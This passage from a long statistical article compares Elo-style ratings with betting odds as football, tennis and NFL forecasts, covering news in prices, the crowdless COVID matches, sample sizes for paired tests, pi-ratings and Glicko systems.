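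Even if betting prices take five minutes to reflect news, that is much faster than an Elo rating, which updates only after the match ends. This delay doesn't matter to someone forecasting next Saturday's match, because both prices and ratings will reflect the latest result by then, but the size of each adjustment does. With a K of 20, a rating closes about 3% of the gap to the team's true strength per match, while bettors can change their estimates by any amount and may overreact.

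### Do closing odds beat opening odds?

If news arrives while betting is open and bettors use it well, closing odds should be more accurate than opening odds. Moskowitz tested this by comparing two returns. The first is the change in a bet's value between the opening and closing price, and the second is the change from the closing price to the result:

return from close to result = α + β × return from open to close

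If bettors respond correctly to news, β is 0, because the price move does not predict what happens next. If the moves are pure noise, β is −1 and the results cancel them completely. A value between −1 and 0 suggests overreaction, and a positive value suggests that prices have not moved far enough.

For bets on the points margin in the NBA and NFL, β was about −0.5, so the results reversed about half of the average move. For example, a team that opened as a 3-point favourite and closed as a 5-point favourite would win by about 4 points on average. The opening and closing lines would then be about equally accurate, so the market looks much worse here than in the study of absent players.

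Both findings can be right. Dare and colleagues selected games with known news, while Moskowitz included every game. His estimate could mean that bettors overreact moderately to news, or that about half of price movement is unrelated to news. In either case, a move that follows a confirmed injury deserves more trust than an unexplained one.

Closing odds are still a sensible default because only they can include a late change to the line-up. Most lines in Moskowitz's data did not move, so the choice between opening and closing odds often makes no difference. When a line does move, the new price is not always more accurate.

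### Matches without crowds

In spring 2020, football stadiums closed to spectators because of the COVID-19 pandemic. Everyone knew about the closures before the matches began, so the matches tested how well bettors judge news rather than how early they hear it. The German Bundesliga restarted on 16 May, before the other big leagues.

Deutscher, Winkelmann and Ötting (2020), in *Bookmakers’ mispricing of the disappeared home advantage in the German Bundesliga*, studied the 83 matches played without crowds in the rest of that season. Home teams won 32.5% of them and away teams 44.6%. On average, the odds had implied that home teams were 7.7 percentage points more likely to win than their opponents. Betting on every away team would have made a profit of 14.7%, and betting on every home team would have lost 33.8%. The bookmakers' error didn't shrink significantly over the nine rounds.

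The odds and the results differed by about 20 percentage points in home wins minus away wins. With 83 matches, the standard error is 8 or 9 points, so bad luck alone is an unlikely but not absurd explanation. Away teams had also done unusually well before the break. Betting on them in that season's matches with crowds would have returned 5.5%, so some of the error may have had nothing to do with empty stadiums.

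Fischer and Haucap also followed the top two German divisions through the next season. They estimate that closing odds overstated the chance of a home win in the Bundesliga by 16.5 percentage points on the first matchday without crowds. The error disappeared after about 23 matchdays, mainly because home teams started winning again. The chance of a home win implied by the odds had fallen by only about 2 points and that of an away win had risen by 3.6, and these adjustments hardly changed afterwards. Unexpectedly high or low numbers of recent home or away wins did not affect the next odds either. Fischer and Haucap see this as a failure to learn from results.

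In the second division, the market seems to have misjudged the direction of the change. Bettors had expected home teams to do slightly worse without crowds, but home wins rose from 41.6% of matches before the pandemic to 43.2% in the rest of the 2019/20 season and 45.1% in the next.

Hegarty and Whelan (2022), in *The Wisdom of No Crowds*, reached almost the opposite conclusion with more leagues. They used 4,338 matches from the top divisions of England, Germany, Italy and Spain, of which 1,862 had no spectators or very few. Home advantage fell by 0.13 goals per match in results and by 0.15 goals in Asian handicap odds, about half its earlier size in both cases. The difference between the two declines is well within the margin of error.

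After the first 40 matches without crowds, the odds already implied that home advantage had dropped by about 0.10 goals, and the estimate later stayed between 0.10 and 0.16. Estimates from the match results were far more erratic. After 80 and 120 matches, they suggested a drop of more than half a goal, which would have made playing at home a serious disadvantage. Bettors mostly ignored this swing, and later results supported their judgment.

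These studies disagree about what happened to home advantage in Germany. Fischer and Haucap think the loss was real and players gradually got used to empty stadiums. They found a slower recovery at clubs with large crowds, which fits that explanation. Hegarty and Whelan think the early Bundesliga results, with only 11 home wins in the first 54 matches, were mostly due to chance. When they left Germany out, they found no significant error in the odds.

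The accident seems the better explanation for at least most of the drop. If empty stadiums hurt home teams that badly, the second division should have shown some sign of it. Referees changed in much the same way in both divisions, giving home teams more yellow cards relative to their opponents. The market did less well in England, where it was a little slow to adjust, and in Italy, where it lowered home advantage even though the final results showed almost no change.

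### What a fixed home-advantage term would have done

An Elo forecaster with a fixed home term would have started with the pre-pandemic value and kept it. For the Bundesliga, the figures from Deutscher and colleagues and from Fischer and Haucap give these values, with average home scores converted into rating points as before:

| Bundesliga matches | Home wins | Average home score | Home advantage in Elo points |
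|---|---|---|---|
| 2014/15 to 2018/19 | 46.2% | 58.7% | 61 |
| 2019/20, with crowds | 43.1% | 54.0% | 28 |
| 2019/20, without crowds | 32.5% | 44.0% | −42 |
| 2020/21, nearly all without crowds | 42.2% | 55.4% | 38 |

In the 83 matches at the end of 2019/20, a fixed home-advantage term of 61 Elo points would have predicted an average home score of 58.7%. The odds implied 53.9%, and the actual figure was 44.0%. The odds were badly wrong, but the fixed term would have been worse. The 80-point term from the running example would have predicted 61.3%. Both Elo predictions are approximate because they treat the average match as one between equal teams.

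More matches would not have corrected the formula's home advantage, because the rating update never changes it, so the usual half-life doesn't apply. Suppose K is 20 and the formula overstates the home team's expected score by 14.7 percentage points. A team then loses about 3 rating points too many in each home match and gains about 3 too many in each away match. These errors largely cancel over a season, so the team's rating stays roughly right, but every forecast still includes the wrong home advantage.

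Re-estimating the term from the latest results would have been risky too, because the resulting estimate of −42 has a standard error of about 30 points. For 2020/21, that estimate would have been 80 points too low, while the old value of 61 would have been only 23 points too high. In the second division, the old value needed hardly any change.

Across the four leagues, halving the home-advantage term at the start was a better choice. If the right home advantage fell from 80 points to about 40, keeping it at 80 would have overstated the home team's expected score by 5.6 percentage points in an even match. A forecaster could have made that change by hand on the same day as the bookmakers. Hegarty and Whelan mention an earlier study of 160 European matches played without spectators, which estimated that home advantage dropped by 0.11 goals. That is close to the eventual figure, but the standard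 error of 0.15 was too large to rule out no drop at all.

### Explaining the 40-point disagreement

In the running example, the ratings put the home team 80 points ahead, including home advantage, and the odds imply 120. You can find out whether news explains the difference by comparing the dates of the news with the dates of the price changes.

The forecaster looks for news that came out after the last match included in each team's rating. Suppose both teams played last Saturday and the ratings include those results. The forecaster lists everything relevant to either team since then, including injuries, suspensions, a new coach and expected line-ups, and notes when each item became public. Bad news for the away team counts as much as good news for the home team. Say the away club announces at two o'clock on Thursday that its main striker is injured.

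The next step is to convert earlier odds into rating differences too. If Monday's odds were 2.00, 3.60 and 3.90, proportional normalisation gives the home team an expected score of 61.8%, or an 83-point rating lead. If the odds stayed there until Thursday afternoon and reached 1.80, 3.70 and 4.75 by that evening, 37 of the 40 points appeared just after the announcement. Several bookmakers should show the same change. Some of the movement may come earlier if there were rumours about the injury.

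The forecaster then has to judge whether the striker is worth 37 points, or about five percentage points of expected score here. The odds on the club's earlier matches without him are a useful comparison. If 37 points is plausible, the rating is missing the news, and the forecast should be close to the market's. Subtracting points from the away team's rating for the injury and then moving the result towards the odds would count the same news twice.

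| What the odds did | News since the last match | Likely explanation | Rating difference to use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved from 83 to 120 after an announcement | Yes, and large enough | The rating lacks the news | About 120 |
| Moved from 83 to 120 gradually | None found | Private information, or overreaction | About 100 |
| Opened near 120 and stayed there | None found | Older changes, or an inaccurate rating | Between 80 and 120 |

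The 100 in the second row comes from assuming that half of an unexplained move is wrong, which is Moskowitz's average for North American sports and a rough guide for football. A value of 100 would give the home team an expected score of about 64%.

In the third case, the forecaster should look further back. If a club sold its best defender ten matches ago and K is 20, about three quarters of the resulting error is still in its rating. The odds on each team's last few matches can help. If they have put the home team about 40 points above its Elo rating every week, this week's news is not the reason. If the gap appears only in home matches, the club's home advantage may be larger than the 80 points in the formula. The gap may also have no specific cause, since 40 points is within the ordinary noise of the ratings.

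## Testing odds against ratings on the same matches

One result could not show whether the 120 points from the odds or the 80 points from the ratings were closer to the truth, so the two have to be compared over many matches. The odds usually forecast better in these tests, but it is hard to tell by how much because several of the best-known tests are small or loosely designed.

### What makes a comparison fair

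Odds and ratings have to forecast the same matches for a fair comparison. Tang and colleagues' Elo forecasts had a log loss of 0.624 on tennis, and a similar system had a log loss of 0.59 in another tennis study. The second system may have scored better only because its matches were easier to predict.

The forecasts should also be made at the same time, so closing odds are a fair comparison only for forecasts made at kick-off. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026) compares AI forecasts of the 2026 World Cup with Polymarket prices recorded when the models made their forecasts.

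The researcher should choose K, the home advantage and the draw parameters using only earlier matches. Someone who tries twenty values of K on a season and reports the best one has used that season's results to improve the forecasts, which bookmakers could not do when they set the odds.

A fair test also requires two or three time constants of earlier matches for the rating to adjust, and a sensible method of estimating draw probabilities. In Szczecinski's simulation, an unrealistic draw rate made the forecasts much worse, so a test that used one would mostly measure the error in converting ratings to probabilities.

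Finally, the test needs a proper score, meaning one that rewards honest probabilities. Log loss, the Brier score and the ranked probability score qualify, but the percentage of correct picks does not.

### How many matches it takes

Subtracting one source's score from the other's in each match removes much of the luck that affects both, such as an upset nobody expected, but the difference is still noisy. In the running example, with the market's probabilities from proportional normalisation and Elo's from Davidson's model, the odds beat Elo by 0.10 in log loss if the home team wins and by 0.04 if the match is a draw, but do worse by 0.26 if the away team wins. Even if the market's probabilities are exactly right, the odds beat Elo by only 0.010 on average, and the standard deviation of the difference is 0.14.

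For the expected gap to be two standard errors wide, the number of matches has to be:

n = (2 × standard deviation of the differences / true gap)²

Suppose the true gap is 0.016, roughly what a 50-point error in the rating difference would produce in a fairly even match, and the standard deviation is 0.2. Then n is (0.4/0.016)², or 625 matches. Even with that many, there is only about a 50% chance of detecting a significant gap. Raising the chance to 80% would take about 1,225 matches.

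| Matches | Example | Standard error | Chance that the worse source finishes ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | First round of the 2026 World Cup | 0.041 | 35% |
| 31 | EURO 2008 | 0.036 | 33% |
| 104 | The whole 2026 World Cup | 0.020 | 21% |
| 380 | A Premier League season | 0.010 | 6% |
| 625 | | 0.008 | 2% |

One tournament therefore settles very little. The comparison that Wunderlich and Memmert made on almost 15,000 club matches is in a different class.

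The standard deviation of 0.2 is an assumption, but real data suggest it is about right. *Match forecasts in UEFA club competitions* compares forecasts from Elo alone with forecasts that weight Elo and squad market value equally. Over 600 matches, the average difference in log loss was 0.009, with a standard error of 0.005, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.12 per match. Forecasts that are half Elo should differ less from Elo than forecasts from a separate source such as odds, so a larger value for odds against Elo makes sense.

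That study also shows that a conclusion can depend on the choice of score. The equal mix did better than Elo on all four of the study's measures, but the difference was significant at the 5% level only on the ranked probability score.

Without pairing, the test would need far more matches. The log loss of a single football forecast has a standard deviation of about 0.4, so testing the odds on one set of matches and the ratings on another would take about 5,000 matches in each set to find the same gap.

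All these figures are calculated as if matches were independent, so a real test needs somewhat more matches than the formula gives. A team that a rating overrates in August is probably still overrated in October, so the same mistake can count many times.

### English football and EURO 2008

Hvattum and Arntzen (2010), in *Using ELO ratings for match result prediction in association football*, tested two versions of Elo on English football. One used only results, and the other also used the margin of victory, so that a 3–0 win counted for more than a 2–1 win. An ordered logit turned each rating difference into probabilities. According to a summary by Kendall (2012), they compared the two versions with six other methods:

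- choosing an outcome at random
- using the past frequencies of home wins, draws and away wins
- two regression models from earlier work by John Goddard on goals and match results
- the average of several bookmakers' odds
- the highest odds on offer

They trained the models on earlier seasons and tested them on the eight seasons from 2000/01 to 2007/08. Both Elo versions did better than the first four methods but significantly worse than the two that used odds.

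This is good evidence because the test data were separate from the data used for fitting, and the sample is large. Even a single division of 20 teams plays 3,040 matches in eight seasons, which gives a standard error of about 0.004 under the earlier assumption. Elo also beat regression models designed for football, so the odds outperformed a reasonably good method.

The data are old, but newer data may not be any more favorable to Elo. Reade and colleagues cite research that found bookmakers' forecasts became more accurate in the 1990s and 2000s as commercial pressure grew. The test also can't show how much of the gap came from news, such as injuries, and how much from the rating's slow response to results.

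Leitner, Zeileis and Hornik (2010), in *Forecasting sports tournaments by ratings of (prob)abilities*, compared bookmakers' odds with Elo and FIFA ratings on EURO 2008, the European football championship. They used each set of ratings to simulate the tournament and find each team's chance of winning it. For the bookmakers, they combined the odds on the tournament winner into a consensus, then worked backwards to the team strengths that would reproduce those chances in the simulation. This let them compare strengths and probabilities across all the sources, and the bookmakers' consensus did best.

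The result agrees with the English study but adds little to it, because EURO 2008 had only 31 matches. The consensus also correctly picked Germany and Spain as the finalists, but it gave that final a probability of about 20.5%. Even if that probability was accurate, such a pick would be wrong about four times out of five.

A later bookmaker forecast was less lucky. *Evaluation of the 2018 FIFA World Cup forecast* reports that Germany, with a 15.8% chance of winning the tournament, went out in the group stage, while Croatia reached the final with a forecast chance of 6%. A single tournament is weak evidence about whether to trust the odds, whether the forecast does well or badly. By 2026, Zeileis's World Cup forecast no longer relied on one source. *Football meets machine learning* combines strengths estimated from past matches, strengths estimated from 24 bookmakers' odds, and player ratings.

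### Eleven models of tennis

Tennis has no draws, which removes one possible source of error. *Searching for the GOAT of tennis win prediction* (Kovalchik, 2016) tested eleven published forecasting methods, including a bookmaker benchmark, on 2,395 men's singles matches from the 2014 season. The benchmark averaged the odds of seven bookmakers after removing the overround with Shin's method.

The Elo system came from the news site FiveThirtyEight. Its K shrinks as a player gains experience:

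K = 250 / (matches played + 5)^0.4

K is about 131 for a player's first match, 39 after 100 matches and 21 after 500. It is 10% larger for matches at the Grand Slams, the four most important tournaments. Kovalchik ran this system once with a single year of earlier results and once with players' whole careers.

| Method | Correct picks | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| Bookmakers | 72% | 0.55 |
| Elo, whole career | 70% | 0.59 |
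| Elo, one year | 67% | 0.60 |
| Official rankings only | 67% | 0.60 |
| Best model of individual points | 67% | 0.63 |
| Bradley-Terry model of games won, two years | 65% | 0.65 |
| Coin toss | 50% | 0.69 |

The bookmakers' log loss was 0.04 lower than career Elo's. Even if the paired differences had a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard error would be only about 0.006, so the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. Elo uses only the record of who beat whom, yet it achieved about 70% of the bookmakers' improvement over a coin toss.

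For matches involving a top-30 player, Elo picked 75% of winners and the bookmakers 76%. In other matches, career Elo picked 64% and the bookmakers 67%. With only one year of results, Elo's figure for the lower-ranked players dropped to 59%, which suggests that a year had too few matches to rate them properly. The near-equal figures for top-30 matches measure only how often each method picked the winner. The breakdown by ranking does not include log loss, so we can't tell from it whether the probabilities were equally good.

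Two details of the test may have favoured Elo. FiveThirtyEight published its formula in 2015 and may have tuned it on results that included the 2014 season used in the test. Kovalchik also left out 105 matches in which a player withdrew beforehand or retired injured. Bettors sometimes know that a player is injured, so these may have been among the matches where the odds had the greatest advantage. Even so, the bookmakers' odds predicted better than Elo. The test covered only one season of men's matches, so the gap may be a different size elsewhere.

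*Dynamic Graph-Based Forecasts of Bookmakers' Odds in Professional Tennis* (2025) assumes that bookmakers' odds behave approximately as if they came from an Elo-style rating, possibly a different one for each surface, though it does not suggest that bookmakers actually use plain Elo. Under this assumption, if the odds give A a 60% chance of beating B, and B a 60% chance of beating C, then A has a 69% chance of beating C. If the assumption is roughly right, bookmakers do better than Elo ratings mainly because they have better estimates of each player's current strength.

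### The 2026 World Cup

The 2026 World Cup is useful for a test with current odds because several forecasters published probabilities before the matches. In *World Cup Forecasts*, Szymanski made two sets, one from Elo ratings that he calculated from international results and the other from each squad's total value on Transfermarkt, a website where users estimate what players are worth. He simulated the tournament 10,000 times with each.

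Elo made Spain the favourite by a wide margin, while squad values gave Spain, France and England similar chances. Szymanski's explanation is that player values mostly reflect performances for clubs, while Elo uses only the national team's results, some of them from matches that the current players did not play in. But a squad's value is a poor guide to how well its players play together.

After the first 24 matches, he reported these average errors, where lower is better:

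| Forecast | Average error | Most likely result happened |
|---|---|---|
| Bookmakers | 0.241 | 13 of 24 |
| Squad values | 0.245 | 13 of 24 |
| Elo | 0.262 | 12 of 24 |

The order is plausible, but the evidence for it would be weak even if the sample were not tiny. Szymanski adds up the squared errors for the three outcomes, divides by 9 and takes the square root. The highest possible error on this scale is 0.471, not 1 as he states. Giving every outcome a probability of one third scores 0.272, so Elo's 0.262 is only slightly better than a forecast that uses no information.

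Taking the square root match by match also makes the score improper. If the market's probabilities in the running example are right, a forecaster who states them has an average error of 0.251, but one who claims that the home team is certain to win has an average error of only 0.219. Because the score rewards overconfidence, it could rank two forecasters in the wrong order even over thousands of matches. The ordinary Brier score does not have this problem.

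The newsletter article *How Do You Grade a Forecast?* used the ordinary Brier score and covered more forecasters. Its market forecast came from betting odds with the overround removed, and it tracked Kalshi's prices separately. PELE, the model from statistician Nate Silver's website, combines more than 150 years of results with players' market values, according to *PELE International Football Rankings* (Silver and George, 2026). Opta, a sports data company, and Dimers, a betting analysis site, supplied forecasts from their own models. The newsletter's first model used only past results.

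The table combines the scores after 31 and 35 matches, from *Why is the Market so Good?*, with those for the completed group stage, from *The Group Stage Was Less Weird Than It Looked* (2026). The last column leaves out the first round of matches.

| Forecaster | After 31 matches | After 35 | Whole group stage | 48 matches from 18 June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Betting market | 0.573 | 0.574 | 0.499 | 0.433 |
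| Kalshi | 0.576 | 0.576 | 0.499 | 0.429 |
| Dimers | 0.571 | 0.566 | 0.501 | 0.436 |
| Opta | 0.571 | 0.579 | 0.502 | 0.440 |
| PELE | 0.596 | 0.582 | 0.509 | 0.432 |
| Results only | 0.615 | 0.604 | 0.548 | 0.477 |

After 31 matches, Opta and Dimers were ahead of the market. Four matches later Opta was behind it, and by the end of the group stage both were. The differences were always too small to mean much. PELE gained 0.11 on the market in the draw between Spain and Cape Verde, which is worth 0.0035 per match over 31 matches, more than Opta's lead of 0.002.

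PELE's record against the market depends heavily on which dates are included. Its forecasts scored about 0.03 per match worse than the market's over the 24 first-round matches and level with them over the next 48. These samples are too small to show whether the model started badly or was just unlucky.

The results-only model is a clearer case. It was last every time, and its mean Brier score over the group stage was 0.049 worse than the market's. If the paired Brier differences have a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error over 72 matches is 0.024, so the gap is about two standard errors. That assumption is reasonable because the model's probabilities often differed greatly from those implied by the odds. For example, Belgium's chance of beating Iran was 47% in the model and 67% in the market.

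Squad values may explain part of the difference. Across the 48 teams, the correlation with points won in the group stage was 0.77 for squad value and 0.68 for the newsletter's Elo rating. Squad values also did better than Elo on Szymanski's scores, but his 24 matches are among the same 72, so this isn't separate confirmation.

Squad values have less of an advantage over Elo in club football than in international football. Judging by the figures in *Match forecasts in UEFA club competitions*, squad values beat Elo by about 0.005 in log loss over 600 matches, but were slightly worse at predicting the difference in expected goals, a measure of the quality of each side's chances. This would make sense if results-only ratings do worse when they have few recent results to use, because clubs play every week, while national teams may play only ten or so matches a year.

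A public model's closeness to the market is not always independent evidence that the model is good, because it may use odds as an input, or its makers may adjust it when its forecasts differ from the odds. Szymanski noticed that his squad-value forecasts were closer to the bookmakers' than his Elo forecasts were, and wondered whether this was "just herding".

The tournament's winner is an even poorer test of the forecasts. Before the tournament began, RealClearMarkets' *Handicapping Gold Versus Silver In the World Cup* (2026) compared PELE and the markets with a forecast from the bank Goldman Sachs, which used Elo ratings to predict goals and simulated 50,000 tournaments. It traced almost every gap between the models and the odds to specific modelling decisions. Spain, PELE's top-rated team and the clear favourite in Szymanski's Elo forecast, then won. But if one forecaster had given Spain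 a 25% chance and another 17%, the win would favour the first forecast by a factor of only about 1.5.

The Sling's *Prediction Markets Outperform The Athletic Subscribers at the World Cup* (2026) reports that Polymarket and Kalshi picked more winners over the whole tournament than readers of The Athletic did. This has little bearing on Elo, because the comparison is of picks rather than probabilities and uses a readers' poll instead of a rating.

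### Better probabilities and betting profit

Some researchers test a rating by betting with it. This doesn't directly measure whether the rating's probabilities are more accurate than the market's, because a forecaster can have better probabilities than the market and still lose money.

Goto and colleagues show how a difference in log loss translates into payouts. If two bookmakers each offer fair odds according to their own probabilities, and one has an average log loss v higher than the other, its winning bets pay more by an average factor of e^v. For a gap of 0.016, the factor is 1.016, so the better forecaster's advantage is worth about 1.6%. That is less than the 3.5% margin in the running example, so betting on every match would lose money, but a bettor could still profit by choosing only the matches with the largest disagreements.

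A bettor can profit without making better probability forecasts than the bookmakers. Backing every away team in the Bundesliga's first matches without crowds made a profit of 14.7%, although that rule produces no probabilities. A bettor who compares many bookmakers can also profit from one firm's outdated price, even with worse forecasts than the average closing odds. If the sample is large enough to rule out luck, a profit shows that some of the prices the bettor accepted were too generous.

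### Pi-ratings against Premier League odds

The best-known claim that a simple rating can beat the odds comes from Constantinou and Fenton (2013), in *Determining the level of ability of football teams by dynamic ratings*. Their "pi-rating" resembles Elo but responds to goals. Each team has one rating for home matches and another for away matches, and both start at 0, the level of an average team. A rating R corresponds to an expected goal difference against an average opponent:

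expected goal difference = 10^(|R|/3) − 1

The difference has the same sign as R. In one of the paper's examples, the home team has a home rating of 1.6 and the visitors have an away rating of −1.2. The home team would beat an average side by 2.41 goals, and the visitors would lose to an average side by 1.51, so the predicted margin is 3.93 goals.

Suppose the home team wins 4–1. It has won by 0.93 goals fewer than predicted, so its rating drops despite the victory. The system first shrinks the error e, so that a huge win does not count for too much:

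adjusted error = 3 × log10(1 + e)

Here the adjusted error is 0.85. The home rating changes by this error times a learning rate, which plays the role of K. With the paper's best-fitting rate of 0.035, the home rating drops by 0.030, from 1.6 to 1.57. The team's away rating drops by 70% of that, because its home performance is also some evidence of how well it plays away. The visitors' ratings rise in the same way.

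Constantinou and Fenton sorted past matches into 28 levels of rating difference and counted the home wins, draws and away wins at each level to get probabilities. They then simulated betting on the 1,900 Premier League matches from 2007/08 to 2011/12. In each match they staked £1 on the outcome for which their probability exceeded the market's by the most, at the best odds any bookmaker offered.

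The 1,887 bets made a profit of £57.62, or 3.1% of the money staked. They lost £33.69 and £24.62 in two of the five seasons and gained £60.16, £19.41 and £36.36 in the other three. Two versions of Elo from Hvattum and Arntzen did considerably worse under the same rule.

The profit could easily be luck. The bets won 32.8% of the time at average odds of 3.14, so the return on a £1 bet had a standard deviation of about £1.47. Over 1,887 bets, the standard error of the total is about £64, which is more than the profit. A bettor with no advantage would do this well almost one time in five.

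The profit also depends on always getting the best odds. It would have disappeared if the odds on the winning bets had been 3% lower, and a customer of one ordinary bookmaker would probably have lost more than 3% on those odds. Some of the best odds may also have been outdated, and so easier to beat than the market as a whole.

It is also unclear which seasons were used to choose the learning rates. According to a draft of the paper, the authors used the seasons from 1997/98 to 2006/07, which would be fair, but the caption of the chart that shows the choice names the five test seasons instead. The caption may be a mistake, but if it is correct, the ratings had an unfair advantage because their learning rates were chosen using the test matches.

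The study therefore doesn't show that pi-ratings give better probabilities than the odds. It doesn't compare the two directly on a proper score, though it could have done so with the same 1,900 matches. The improvement over Elo is more believable, since goals contain information that a win, draw or loss leaves out. But the study measured that improvement by profit too, with the same large random error.

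### Exact scores in the Premier League

A model also succeeded in predicting exact scores, where the odds are less accurate. Reade and colleagues compared the average bookmaker odds with a bivariate Poisson model on 760 matches from 2016/17 and 2017/18. This standard statistical model predicts how many goals each team will score and allows for conditions that affect both teams, such as the weather. Its inputs include each team's attacking and defensive strength, Elo rating, league position and recent form, and whether the team is still in the FA Cup.

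They used what economists call a forecast-encompassing test. It relates what happened to both sets of probabilities at once:

outcome = a + b × model's probability + c × odds-implied probability

If b is clearly above 0 and c is not, the odds add nothing useful to the model. This was the result for exact scores, so the model's probabilities were better there, although both sources were biased. Neither showed a general bias on match results (win, draw or loss).

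The model beat the odds partly because of the method used to convert the odds into probabilities. Reade and colleagues removed the overround by proportional normalisation, which left the favourite-longshot bias in the odds on rare scores. The power method would have reduced that bias and might have closed some of the gap. It would be worth repeating the test with the power method before concluding that the model captures information about scores that bettors lack.

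This result isn't strong evidence for Elo either, because the rating is only one of many inputs. The model's main advantage may be that it assigns probabilities to rare scores consistently. Few bettors can reliably judge whether a 4–4 draw is a 1-in-1,000 or a 1-in-2,000 chance.

The better probabilities did not lead to dependable profits. If a 12% overround is spread evenly, a score that the market gives an 11% chance (about the long-run frequency of 1–1) is worth backing only if its true chance is above 12.3%. Simple bets on exact scores, winning margins and total goals made no substantial or consistent profit over the two seasons. Bets on results made a small profit, but at typical odds of 2.50 the average return over 760 bets has a standard error of more than four percentage points, so the profit could easily be luck.

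## Making a rating respond sooner

A forecaster can bring plain Elo's accuracy closer to that of betting odds by adjusting ratings more after each result when a competitor's strength may have changed, or by adding information such as winning margins, line-ups and squad values. Either method can also make the forecasts worse.

Paine (2015), in *NFL Elo Ratings Are Back!*, reprints Nate Silver's explanation that a team with a FiveThirtyEight NFL rating of 1,550 before a game should, on average, still have 1,550 points after it. If the forecaster could predict a rise, the rating should have been higher already. A forecaster can test this by checking whether a team's last rating change predicts its next surprise, S − E. The rating moves too slowly if rises tend to precede good surprises, and too fast if they tend to precede bad ones. The log loss on later matches then measures how much the problem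 matters.

### A larger K after a change

FIDE and FiveThirtyEight's tennis ratings use a larger K for newcomers, and a forecaster can do the same for an established team that has changed. Take the team that lost a player worth 100 points, and suppose the forecaster raises K from 20 to 60 for ten matches, then lowers it again. With the same approximations as before, the typical errors in rating points are:

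| Matches since the loss | K = 20 throughout | Temporary K of 60 | Temporary K of 60, but strength never changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 96 | 90 | 63 |
| 10 | 86 | 81 | 70 |
| 20 | 70 | 66 | 59 |

The larger K reduces the error by only about 5 points. If the player makes no difference, it increases the error after ten matches from 42 points to 70. At that point, the larger K is worthwhile only if the team's strength has changed by almost 90 points or more. Few events in a season change a team's strength that much, but a newcomer's first rating can easily be wrong by more.

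A better starting rating also makes new teams' ratings more accurate. FiveThirtyEight originally gave new NFL teams 1,500 points, the league average. In 2015 it lowered this to 1,300, roughly the level at which expansion teams had played since 1970. With a K of 20, half of that 200-point error would have remained after 24 games, more than a season.

### Glicko and Glicko-2

The statistician Mark Glickman invented the Glicko system in the mid-1990s. It gives each player a rating and a rating deviation (RD), which measures how uncertain the rating is. Glickman, in *Glicko-Boost*, sets out the update. Without home advantage, and for one match against an opponent with rating r_j and deviation RD_j, it is:

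g = 1 / √(1 + 3q²RD_j²/π²)

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−g(r − r_j)/400))

1/RD_new² = 1/RD² + q²g²E(1 − E)

r_new = r + q × g × RD_new² × (S − E)

Here q is ln 10/400, or 0.00576. The factor g gives less weight to results against opponents with uncertain ratings. The product q × g × RD_new² does the job of K, so the step grows with the uncertainty. Each match reduces the RD, and the passage of time increases it:

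RD after a gap = √(RD² + c²), up to a maximum of 350

Suppose a team rated 1,700 beats an equally rated opponent on neutral ground, and both have an RD of 60. Then g is 0.982, the team's RD falls to 59, and it gains 10 points, as with a K of 20. Now suppose instead that the team changed its squad just before the match, and the forecaster thinks its strength may have moved by about 100 points in either direction. Variances add, so its RD before the match becomes √(60² + 100²), or 117. The same win now adds 35 points, as with a K of 69. The opponent's RD is still 60, so it loses only about 9.

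The equivalent K then falls as results come in, to 51 in the fifth match and 40 in the tenth. After five matches, the rating has closed 36% of the gap on average, compared with 14% for a fixed K of 20. But the typical error is still about 95 points, compared with 105 for the fixed K (both figures allow for ordinary changes of 10 points between matches). Glicko's steps are close to the best possible from results alone, so adjusting the step size further would help little.

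A larger RD also hardly affects the next forecast. If the home team in the running example has an RD of 117 and the away team has an RD of 60, Glickman's forecasting formula lowers the home team's expected score from 61.3% to 60.5%. The RD reflects the chance that a team's strength has changed, but not whether it rose or fell, so someone who knows that a good player is injured also needs to subtract points from the team's rating.

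Glicko-2 adds a third number, the volatility, which controls how fast the rating deviation (RD) grows. Glickman (2000), in *The Glicko-2 System for Rating Players in Head-to-Head Competition*, explains that results inconsistent with a player's rating lead to larger rating changes and more uncertainty, until the results become consistent again. The rating can therefore respond sooner without the forecaster having to know that something has changed.

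This suits online chess better than football, because people may play dozens of online chess games in a week. Glickman recommends updating in batches that average at least 10 to 15 games per player, according to a quotation in the software package *glicko two*. That is about a third of a football season and most of an NFL season. Updating after every match, as Lichess does, avoids the wait, but one result provides very little evidence about volatility.

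Glicko-Boost, which Glickman entered in a chess forecasting competition, increases a player's RD after an exceptionally good month and then recalculates the rating for that month. In his invented example, a player rated 2,075 scores 5.5 out of 6 against opponents rated about 200 points higher. The player's rating rises to 2,330 with the boost, compared with 2,265 without it. A player gets the boost for a score so good that chance alone would exceed it 2.5% of the time. Among 10,000 active players whose strength has not changed, about 250 would get a boost each month. Bad results never trigger a boost, so the method doesn't speed up the correction for a player in decline.

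### Winning margins and match statistics

A 4–0 win is usually better evidence of strength than a 1–0 win. If margins make each match more informative, a rating can take larger steps without becoming noisier. FiveThirtyEight's NFL ratings multiply a K of 20 by:

ln(margin + 1) × 2.2 / (0.001 × (winner's rating − loser's rating) + 2.2)

Between equal teams, the multiplier is 1.39 for a 3-point win, 2.08 for a 7-point win and 3.09 for a 21-point win, so these ratings adjust faster than a K of 20 suggests. *Is the Football Power Index a Good Bet?* reports that the median change in 2022 was 17 rating points per game, while a K of 20 without the multiplier moves equal teams by 10. This implies an effective K of at least 34 and a half-life of roughly 14 games instead of 24.

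The second part of the formula corrects for the tendency of favourites to win by more than underdogs do. Without it, good teams' ratings would drift upwards. A 14-point win has a multiplier of 2.48 if the winner was rated 200 rating points above its opponent, and 2.98 if it was rated 200 below.

Moreland and Superdock instead use the margin to redefine a win. They keep a separate set of ratings for each margin. One set, for example, counts only victories by more than 7 points as wins. This lets them forecast the margin as well as the winner, but they have to maintain many more ratings.

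Match statistics can help separate good play from luck. Silver Bulletin's *How our ELWAY forecasts work* describes Nate Silver's current NFL model, which gives a lot of weight to yards per play, first downs, completed passes and sacks because they predict future performance best. Turnovers and penalties can decide a game but are more random, so they get less weight. The model also adjusts the team's figures upwards when it has a big lead late in a game, because it gains fewer yards while trying to run out the clock.

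### What the extensions added in the Premier League

*An Adaptive Glicko-2 Rating Framework for Probabilistic Football Forecasting and Season Simulation*, from July 2026, tested several of these ideas on 3,040 Premier League matches from 2008/09 to 2015/16. The last three seasons, with 1,140 matches, were the final test. The table shows how much each extension improved on standard Glicko-2 when added alone, and how the best combination and the market compared:

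| Forecast | Log loss | Gain over standard Glicko-2 | Ranked probability score |
|---|---|---|---|
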